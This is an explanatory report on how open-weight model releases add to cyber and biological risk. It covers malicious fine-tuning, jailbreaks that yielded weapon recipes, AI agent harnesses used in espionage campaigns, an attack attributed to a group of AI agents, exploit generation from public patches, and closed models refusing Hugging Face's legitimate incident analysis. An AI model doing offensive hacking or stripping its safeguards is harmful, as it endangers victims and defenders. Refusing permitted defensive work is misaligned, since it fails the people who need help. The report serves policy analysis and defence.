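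A licence could give a developer some influence over the companies that host its model. K3.1 Pro's licence, like Kimi K3's, requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Very large products must also display the model's name. These conditions are about money and credit, but Moonshot could use the same agreement to require filters and logs. That would cover the hosts with the most customers but not the small ones.

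Tracing a model's origin helps investigators more than it restrains users. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights to identify its model later, but ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model can make existing watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, so a regulator that found a dangerous model on sale could probably establish which original it came from. Tracing the origins of every model on a hosting hub would take millions of comparisons, and current methods do not handle merged models with several parents.

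Casper and colleagues describe a third kind of tracing, proof of training, that could help settle claims like Tencent's. A developer would use cryptography to prove that a model's training data left out certain material, without revealing the rest of the data. This takes far too much computation for models trained on trillions of tokens, and existing methods can check only simple facts about the data. For now, outsiders who want to know what a filter achieved have to obtain the weights and try to undo it.

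## What a release adds to harm and to defence

Even if anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, the release adds to harm only if attackers can do more with the model than they could have done without it. Its marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, added up over all outcomes. Defenders will prevent some attacks because they have the model, so the difference has two parts:

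marginal risk = *A* − *D*

Here *A* is the expected harm from attacks that succeed only because of the release, and *D* is the expected harm from attacks that defenders stop only because of it. If *A* is 30 units and *D* is 10, the release adds 20 units of expected harm. If *D* is 40 instead, the release reduces expected harm by 10 units.

By this definition, alarming output does not prove that a model adds risk. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security firm Mindgard needed a week of prompting to get around the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which then produced recipes for methamphetamine and the nerve agent sarin. To learn how much risk the model adds, testers would have to check whether the recipes work and whether someone with the same skills could have found them elsewhere.

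### The choice of baseline

People who agree on what a model can do may disagree about its marginal risk, because they compare the release with different alternatives. In the invented example below, the expected harm from one kind of attack is 150 units a year if a developer publishes its model.

| What the release is compared with | Expected harm without the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
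| The internet and ordinary tools, with no AI | 100 | 50 |
| The same, plus open-weight models already available | 130 | 20 |
| The same, plus closed models that attackers sometimes manage to misuse | 138 | 12 |
| The same, plus an equally capable model that a rival will publish in six months | 144 | 6 |

If the rival will publish, the definition calls for the last row, because the world without the release still includes everything else attackers could use, including the rival's model. But that row depends on a forecast, and developers who act on the forecast can make it come true. If two developers each expect the other to publish, each can call its own marginal risk small, and both models come out. The top row is easier to study, but it measures what AI as a whole contributes to harm, not what one more model adds.

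Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that marginal-risk results can mislead, partly because it is hard to agree on a baseline. Zhang wants developers to state which attacker they are considering before they test, and describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The attacker matters because a state laboratory and a lone novice have different alternatives to the model. A model that explains routine virology adds almost nothing to what the laboratory can already do, but it may help the novice a good deal.

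### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that adds no more than 10% to the current level of risk. Five releases in a row that each add exactly 10% would all pass, but together they would raise risk by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The increases compound because each published model, which nobody can take back, becomes part of the baseline for the next.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how quickly the baseline for marginal risk moves. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b was a new model whose marginal risk OpenAI had to estimate. Fifteen months later, it was one of twelve open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, with which Beam's developer compared Beam's biological abilities. The developer rated Beam as having a "Limited effect" on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That rating may well be right, but a limited effect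 in late 2026 adds to a much higher starting point than in 2025.

A fixed baseline would limit how much risk can build up over successive releases. If the rule measured every model against the original 100 and allowed a total rise of 25%, the third release would fail. But a developer who obeys the rule may achieve nothing if others ignore it. Marginal risk is therefore the better guide to what one developer's decision will change, while a government needs the total risk to judge whether defences are adequate.

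Total risk also depends on what defenders do between releases. If each release raises the total by 10%, defenders can keep it level by cutting it by about 9% before the next one. Whether they can work that fast depends heavily on the kind of attack.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Few developers have published a detailed estimate of what their release would add. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published with gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. To estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it themselves to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

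For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they let the model write and run code and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered models with closed and open-weight ones on tests of dangerous capability.

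The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework for both biology and cybersecurity. Gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The study compared the altered model with open-weight models to estimate marginal risk. It also compared the model with o3, which helped to show that the altered model stayed below a fixed level of danger.

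On a biology test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On that test, at least, the gap between closed and open-weight models was too small to offer much protection. The two Chinese models were already public, which also weakens the case that gpt-oss added much.

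Such a study can miss dangers, because another attacker may find a better way to train the model. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI was also evaluating its own product. Still, it answered a harder question than it would have by testing the model as released, and other developers could repeat the method.

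Its conclusions are now out of date for anything except gpt-oss. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and CAISI found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Z.AI followed it two months later with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 specifically in security work and delayed the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The company then published them under a licence with very few restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI argued in 2025 that gpt-oss fell short of a dangerous level, whereas Z.AI relied on its staged release.

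### GLM-5.2 and the help an attacker can get

Capability scores understate the difference between an open-weight model and a closed one if the closed model refuses to help. When the safety organisation SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, it found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

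The weaker model may therefore be more useful to an attacker who takes what each model offers. As Henry Papadatos of SaferAI put it, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." To estimate marginal risk, a developer should compare its model with the help attackers can actually get from closed models, including by bypassing safeguards, rather than with those models' best scores.

Other testers broadly support SaferAI's findings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines, as an attacker might, and tested it on bounded tasks, longer attack scenarios and open-ended research on real targets. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was strong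 at reverse engineering, attacks on memory and custom exploits, and did best on the bounded tasks.

Attackers can train refusals away, so GLM-5.2's refusal rate matters mainly for people who use the model unmodified, often through a hosting service, and for how quickly a newcomer can start.

### The attacks CrowdStrike traced to a DeepSeek model

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a hacking campaign by Vapor Panda, its name for an espionage group linked to China. The group began using a program called ARTEX on 17 October and over eleven days attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, together with a second commercial model that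 CrowdStrike could not identify.

ARTEX is a harness that runs several AI agents together. One agent divides an intrusion into tasks and passes them to others, which record what they learn in a shared file. When one route into a network failed, the agents tried another. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations after the break-in, but the total was probably much larger. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) cites a report by the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, a figure that includes intrusions CrowdStrike inferred with only moderate confidence. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

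The agents used familiar techniques. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the body's mail directory. Apparently nobody had replaced the keys since, so the agent could use them to forge an administrator's credentials and read the mail. Vapor Panda had been active since 2021 without any known AI tools of this kind, so AI probably added speed and breadth more than the ability to break in. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that such tools will let "small teams" attack many targets at once.

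CrowdStrike's finding connects a DeepSeek model to real harm, but it is unclear from press accounts whether the hackers ran downloaded weights or paid for DeepSeek's own hosted service. The case against release is stronger if they ran the weights themselves, because nobody could have cut them off. If they used the service, DeepSeek could have monitored and banned them but did not stop them, which would be a failure of hosted control.

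The campaign might still have succeeded without DeepSeek. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that, according to its documentation, ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A year earlier, another Chinese state-sponsored group had run most of an espionage campaign through Claude. But Anthropic could ban that group and warn its victims, and an attacker who expects to be banned has a reason to prefer a model that nobody else controls.

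State-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software, according to research by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, reported in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The research suggests that hackers choose DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly powerful and permissive. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers also wanted Western models, but that getting past their stricter guardrails took much more effort. Some groups nevertheless used ChatGPT or Claude Code.

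The doubling comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the groups may have grown or received new orders in the same period. TeamT5 also could not always identify the model. But hackers' preference for a permissive model suggests that the safeguards on closed models hinder them, and that a freely available alternative reduces that hindrance. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. For now, the cost of running the largest open-weight models may limit their harm more than any safeguard does.

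### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

In October 2026, software makers and researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical vulnerabilities, including one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where companies store and build their code. Commentators called the month "Black October". The disclosures came some weeks after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, and they led Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, to reconsider his view of the danger.

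A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 was as capable at hacking, and its weights had been available for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He thought advocates of restriction had in effect predicted that open-weight models would cripple computer systems, and that this prediction was probably wrong.

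After the disclosures, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster.

Lambert cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer as soon as the user visited it. He points out that a criminal would still have to bring victims to the page, and that finding the exploit is only one stage of an attack.

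Nobody has publicly traced the October wave to open-weight models. Closed models are at least as likely to explain much of it, since Anthropic had been giving Mythos to maintainers of critical software since April and reported that its partners were finding flaws faster than they could repair them. A disclosure is also often good news, because it usually means that someone reported a flaw so that its maker could fix it. But attackers can use a published fix to work out where the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not installed the fix.

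The table separates what investigators or researchers have traced from what remains unknown.

| Event | Link to an open-weight model | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda's attacks on more than 200 organisations | A DeepSeek model did most of the AI work | Whether the group ran the weights itself, and how many attacks would have succeeded anyway |
| Increase in attacks by Chinese state-linked groups | Scripts and logs show that several used DeepSeek | How much of the increase AI caused |
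| Epoch AI's attack on Firefox | GLM-5.3 produced it in a research project | Whether criminals have done the same |
| Attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America | None established; the model ran on the attackers' server, which suggests one they controlled | Which model it was |
| The October wave of vulnerabilities | None established | Which tools found the flaws, and who used them first |

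The security company Kaspersky reported the attacks on schools and universities. According to Help Net Security, the intruders broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing an AI agent. The agent and its operators then took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts. Kaspersky did not name the model, and the attackers may have run only the harness on their server and sent its requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

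CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October, according to the CyberScoop report. Attackers are adopting agents quickly, and CrowdStrike may also have become better at recognising them. The figures don't distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. The release of ARTEX may also have mattered as much as any model. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, iTnews reports, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

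### Hugging Face's investigation

The clearest example of an open-weight model helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 attack on its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried closed models, but they blocked its requests because the attacker's log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable.

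Hugging Face used AI agents running GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the attack's timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the passwords and keys it contained, never left the company's systems. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

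Vetted access to a closed model such as Claude Mythos would probably have solved the problem of refusals, but only if Hugging Face had obtained approval before the attack. Anthropic did not open its three levels of access for security teams until October.

Privacy would have been harder to solve. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have applied to the log, which contained working credentials. Changing the credentials first would have reduced that danger but caused some delay. Investigators may also have reason to distrust a provider. At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, which turned out to have been carried out by a group of OpenAI's agents. If the investigators had relied on OpenAI for the analysis, they would have sent their evidence to the company responsible.

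Vetted access could therefore have worked in this case, with enough preparation and suitable terms for storing data. It is less likely to help a small company that has never applied, or one in a country the provider does not cover. Such companies may also lack the hardware to run GLM-5.2, although they can rent the hardware or hire a firm that has it.

The same baseline applies to benefits as to harms. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month when Hugging Face needed it, and it was good enough to read the logs. The next release adds to defence only if it does something useful that GLM-5.2 cannot. Reading an attacker's commands also takes less hacking ability than inventing new exploits, so a model whose developer had left out some offensive skills might also have done the job. The episode is a strong argument for having a capable open-weight model available, but a weaker one for publishing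 each new frontier model.

### Attack and defence in computer security

Zhang thinks the balance may favour attackers, at least at first, though supporters of release expect defenders to benefit from having the same tools. Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works, and they can't yet fully trust AI tools to change important systems. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the same view.

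Whether a release does more for attackers or defenders depends heavily on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a newly published model can find 100 flaws in a widely used program, and attackers could already exploit 20 of them. Within a month, the program's maintainers use the model to fix 90 flaws, and 70% of users install the new version. Those users are still exposed to 10 flaws and everyone else to all 100, so the average exposure is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 flaws, nearly twice the 20 before the release. After a year, the maintainers have fixed 98 flaws and 95% of users are up to date. The average exposure is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9 flaws, about a third of the level before the release.

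With these invented numbers, the release does harm in the first month but good after a year. If the maintainers had received the model a year early, through a programme such as Project Glasswing, most users would have been protected before attackers got it, and exposure would never have reached 37. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise urges defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

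However, early access of this kind reaches only the maintainers a company selects, while a published model also reaches volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs. But some systems, such as hospital equipment and old industrial controllers, may go for years without an update. Their owners gain little from a model that finds flaws, and attackers who have one can do them considerable harm.

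Open-weight models have very probably added to the harm from cyberattacks already, mainly by letting people who could already hack do so faster and against more targets. Nobody has measured how much, but the harm has fallen short of the general collapse that some people feared. iTnews quotes a Google researcher who saw the ARTEX attacks as a warning shot and noted no evidence yet of hacking without a person in charge. Defenders have gained too, and their gains should grow as they repair flaws. Another release at the level of GLM-5.3 would probably change little. The first open release of a much stronger hacking model would probably do net harm for some months, unless defenders had already used an equally strong model to find and repair the flaws.

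### What the laboratory trial found about biology

There is much less evidence of actual harm in biology, and more of the argument concerns what might happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now consider a major AI-enabled attack with biological, chemical or cyber weapons a credible concern. That concern can justify precautions, but it is little evidence of how much any one model adds to the risk.

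The best direct test so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

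The trial is valuable because it measured hands-on work. Models had been scoring well on written tests, but this did not turn novices into competent virologists. The trial compared using AI models with using the internet alone, so its result covers everything the models contributed. If all of them together added little for novices in 2025, one open-weight release could not have added much for the same people.

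With so few successes, though, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. A trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of half, from 6.6% to 9.9%. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, at which 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they fit a modest benefit better than no benefit.

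The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Developers have released several generations since mid-2025, and newer models are more reliable at looking up papers, planning experiments and interpreting photographs of failed experiments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, compared with about 22% for human experts. Anthropic's Mythos model did better than three quarters of the human participants on a biological sequence design task.

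Those scores show that the models have changed since the trial, but a novice using them might still fail. Mid-2025 models also did well on written tests, and the novices who used them mostly failed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes trials that measure how much a model helps people as the most relevant evidence about risk, but notes that developers have no standard way of running them and that only Anthropic has published trials with experts. A developer would learn far more from a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues, using a leading open-weight model with its refusals removed, than from another written exam.

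The trial also leaves out people who already have laboratory skills, who are rarer than novices but far more likely to succeed. A working virologist doesn't need help growing cells but might use a model to choose among experiments or analyse results, as some of the scientists in Anthropic's September report did.

### Why defence is slower in biology

Advocates of keeping these abilities closed argue that biology favours the attacker because countermeasures take years. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed, and most have taken many years. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public exceptionally fast, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic code, but more than a million people had died by then. Governments can prepare in advance by stockpiling protective equipment,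 watching for new outbreaks and requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders, but these measures also take years to put in place.

AI can speed up some of this work, and an open-weight model could help a vaccine laboratory that wants to keep its data private. But designing a vaccine candidate is often one of the quicker steps. A better model helps much less with shortening clinical trials or building factories, so *D* is likely to grow slowly after a release. *A* may grow slowly too, because an attacker also has to do laboratory work, obtain materials and avoid being noticed. The low success rates in both groups of the trial show how difficult these steps are.

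No public evidence shows that an open-weight model has helped anyone cause harm with biological weapons, and the trial makes a large effect on novices in 2025 unlikely. This evidence reasonably supports releasing gpt-oss and similar models, but not the first open release of a model that can seriously help novices or experts. A mistake in biology could kill far more people than one in cybersecurity, and defenders could not repair the damage with an update. Caution also has a smaller downside in biology, because a developer can leave specialist virology out of the training data and still publish a model that is useful for nearly everything else.

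## How long holding weights back delays access

If a developer keeps a dangerous model closed and a competitor later publishes the weights of an equally capable one, attackers can download that one instead. Holding weights back therefore delays attackers but seldom stops them for good. Defenders can still gain a lot from the delay if it lasts long enough for them to act.

### How researchers measure the lag

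The usual method takes an open-weight model's score and measures the lag from the date any closed model first scored at least as high to the open-weight model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method in June 2026 to an index of hard benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60, and open-weight developers could take much longer than 3.4 months to match it.

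Figures from Epoch AI also support this. In May, it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, a combined score for general ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. At that pace, an open-weight developer would need more than twice the four-month lag to match the closed models available at the time.

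The lag between open-weight models and the frontier needs to be measured separately for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test that the institute ran on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the first, the models attempted 70 tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level, that each involve a single skill such as reverse engineering. In the second, they had to attack a simulated network from start to finish. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence about the lag, because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

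In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on a separate cyber index. Epoch AI built that index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by how long a skilled person would need, in hours, for the tasks they can complete.

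| Measurement in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July | Single hacking skills | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
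| Barry, October | Mostly exploit building, by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

On these figures, open-weight models trail by somewhat more in hacking than in general ability. It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's July result was a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025, but Barry's longer figure came later and from different tests. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly less than the May 2026 figure. None of the figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

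According to Mozilla's report, the task length that open-weight models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months puts closed models 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling ahead, so they can handle tasks 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as long. Open-weight models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 of a doubling each month, so if both trends continued, they would draw level in about eleven months and then pull ahead. One reason to doubt this extrapolation is that developers who learn partly from the outputs of closed models can catch up quickly, but would need another source of progress to overtake those models.

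The lag also depends on the user's hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A hobbyist may therefore wait longer than a company that can rent a rack of chips to run Kimi K3.

### Comparisons on a single date

In November 2026, WIRED reported on a study by Vals, a company that evaluates AI. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81% of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model achieved 21.

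Nobody can convert that difference into months, but the models also differ in cost. An attempt with DeepSeek cost two or three dollars, while one with GPT-6 Sol cost between 17 and 46. An attacker could therefore make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of even the cheapest attempt with GPT-6 Sol. If some of DeepSeek's failures were bad luck, repeated attempts might let the weaker model do as well on the same budget. AISI found a similar pattern in July. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost 12.50 dollars per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

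Some tests show no lag between open-weight and closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes one by the Israeli firm A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of several newly built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested. But the test included no Claude models, and finding planted flaws in a web application is much easier than carrying out a long attack. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading models.

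Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough estimate of how long one decision to hold weights back delayed access to similar capabilities. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from flaws in the Chrome browser, according to a social media post that Mediafax reproduces. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, scored 54.4 in the results Moonshot published, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 in early November. Different testers produced these scores, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, anyone could download a model roughly as good at building exploits five to seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

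The delay was real, though some observers had already dismissed it. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments could no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. GLM-5.2 had just come out, but CAISI judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

### Better harnesses, distillation and theft

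Attackers don't always have to wait for a better model, because a better harness (the software around a model) can make up part of the difference. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) points to Aisle, a Czech company that used a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. A good harness helps closed models too, so it may leave the lag between open and closed models unchanged. For a defender, though, the important date is when attackers can first do a particular job, and a better harness brings that date forward even if nobody releases new weights.

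Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, shortens the lag. It gives a developer worked examples of skills that the closed model's developer used far more computing power to build. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced about 24,000 fake accounts to Chinese companies collecting Claude's answers for this purpose. In July Moonshot denied a similar accusation from the Trump administration about Kimi K3. The dispute is partly about permission, since many developers distil their own models, or other developers' models with their consent.

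How much distillation contributes is unclear. Amodei wrote in the statement Anthropic published in July that it could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but could not make them equal or superior. The White House claimed in a memorandum of 23 April that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability.

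Kimi K3 initially seemed to fit the White House's view. Its general ability was close to that of the leading closed models, but it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. One plausible reason is that closed models block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. If so, the filters that protect against direct misuse also slow competitors in the most dangerous subjects. But the effect would be temporary, since Kimi K3.1 Pro more than doubled its predecessor's score in about three months.

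Theft could end the delay at once. Someone who steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for a competitor to match it, and if the thief posts the weights online, nobody else has to wait either. A spy agency would more likely keep them to itself, so the public might never learn that an attacker had them.

People disagree about how bad a leak of Mythos would have been. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert thought a leak would only have accelerated existing trends, mainly because the month after GLM-5.3's release was quiet. But by then defenders had been using Mythos to repair software for almost five months. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of those repairs, so the quiet September is weak evidence about what they would have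 done with it.

### What defenders can do in six months

Software makers can fix many security bugs in that time. Mozilla fixed 423 in Firefox in April, after it received access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Mozilla may be an unusually keen customer, so a comparison across companies is more informative. The post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on thirteen large American firms that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Each month, they disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm than expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology firms without access, an increase of about 120% on the usual 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, or roughly 12 flaws a month. Over six months, that would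 amount to between about 900 and 2,800 extra flaws across the thirteen firms. Even the lower figure could be too high, because Anthropic chose the firms and they may have been about to invest more in security anyway.

Even a quick fix leaves users exposed for a short time. Browser makers often publish a change to their code days or weeks before the update reaches users, a delay called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, explain how Epoch AI's attack on Firefox exploited that gap. They gave GLM-5.3 information about a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since. The model worked out which changes were security fixes and what flaws they repaired, then combined flaws into an attack.

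The attack worked on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, at about 1,000 dollars each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the research, adds that the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack. Each also relied on one unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar effort against Chrome cost about 100,000 dollars and failed.

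*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who have not yet installed it. This precaution is less effective if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the published code. Software makers can respond by shortening the patch gap, the time between publishing a fix and users installing it. Doing so takes far fewer resources than matching every attacker's model. Until they do, a six-month head start lets them find many flaws early but still leaves users exposed for a short time after each fix.

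Most institutions are slower. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If defenders need *T* months to protect themselves and the weights are held back for *L* months, attackers have *T* − *L* months to use the weights before defenders are protected, or none if *L* is longer. The table uses invented values of *T* and a delay of six months, and assumes that defenders start on the day the closed model appears.

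| Defence | Time needed | Months exposed without the delay | Months exposed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser maker repairs the flaws and most users update | 2 months | 2 | 0 |
| A hospital isolates or replaces its old equipment | 24 months | 24 | 18 |
| A government makes DNA suppliers screen their orders | 36 months | 36 | 30 |

The delay fully protects the browser's users, and it removes a quarter of the hospital's exposure but only a sixth of the DNA screening's. Six months without attacks is still valuable, particularly if each month carries a small chance of catastrophe, but the risk returns when the delay ends.

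The table suits medical countermeasures poorly, because a laboratory can't start developing a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet, so a head start helps only with general preparation. Once an outbreak begins, even a vaccine developed as fast as those for Covid-19 would take longer than nearly all the measured lags. For biology, a delay of a few months would matter mainly if it gave governments time to arrange a longer one.

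### Alexander's case for waiting

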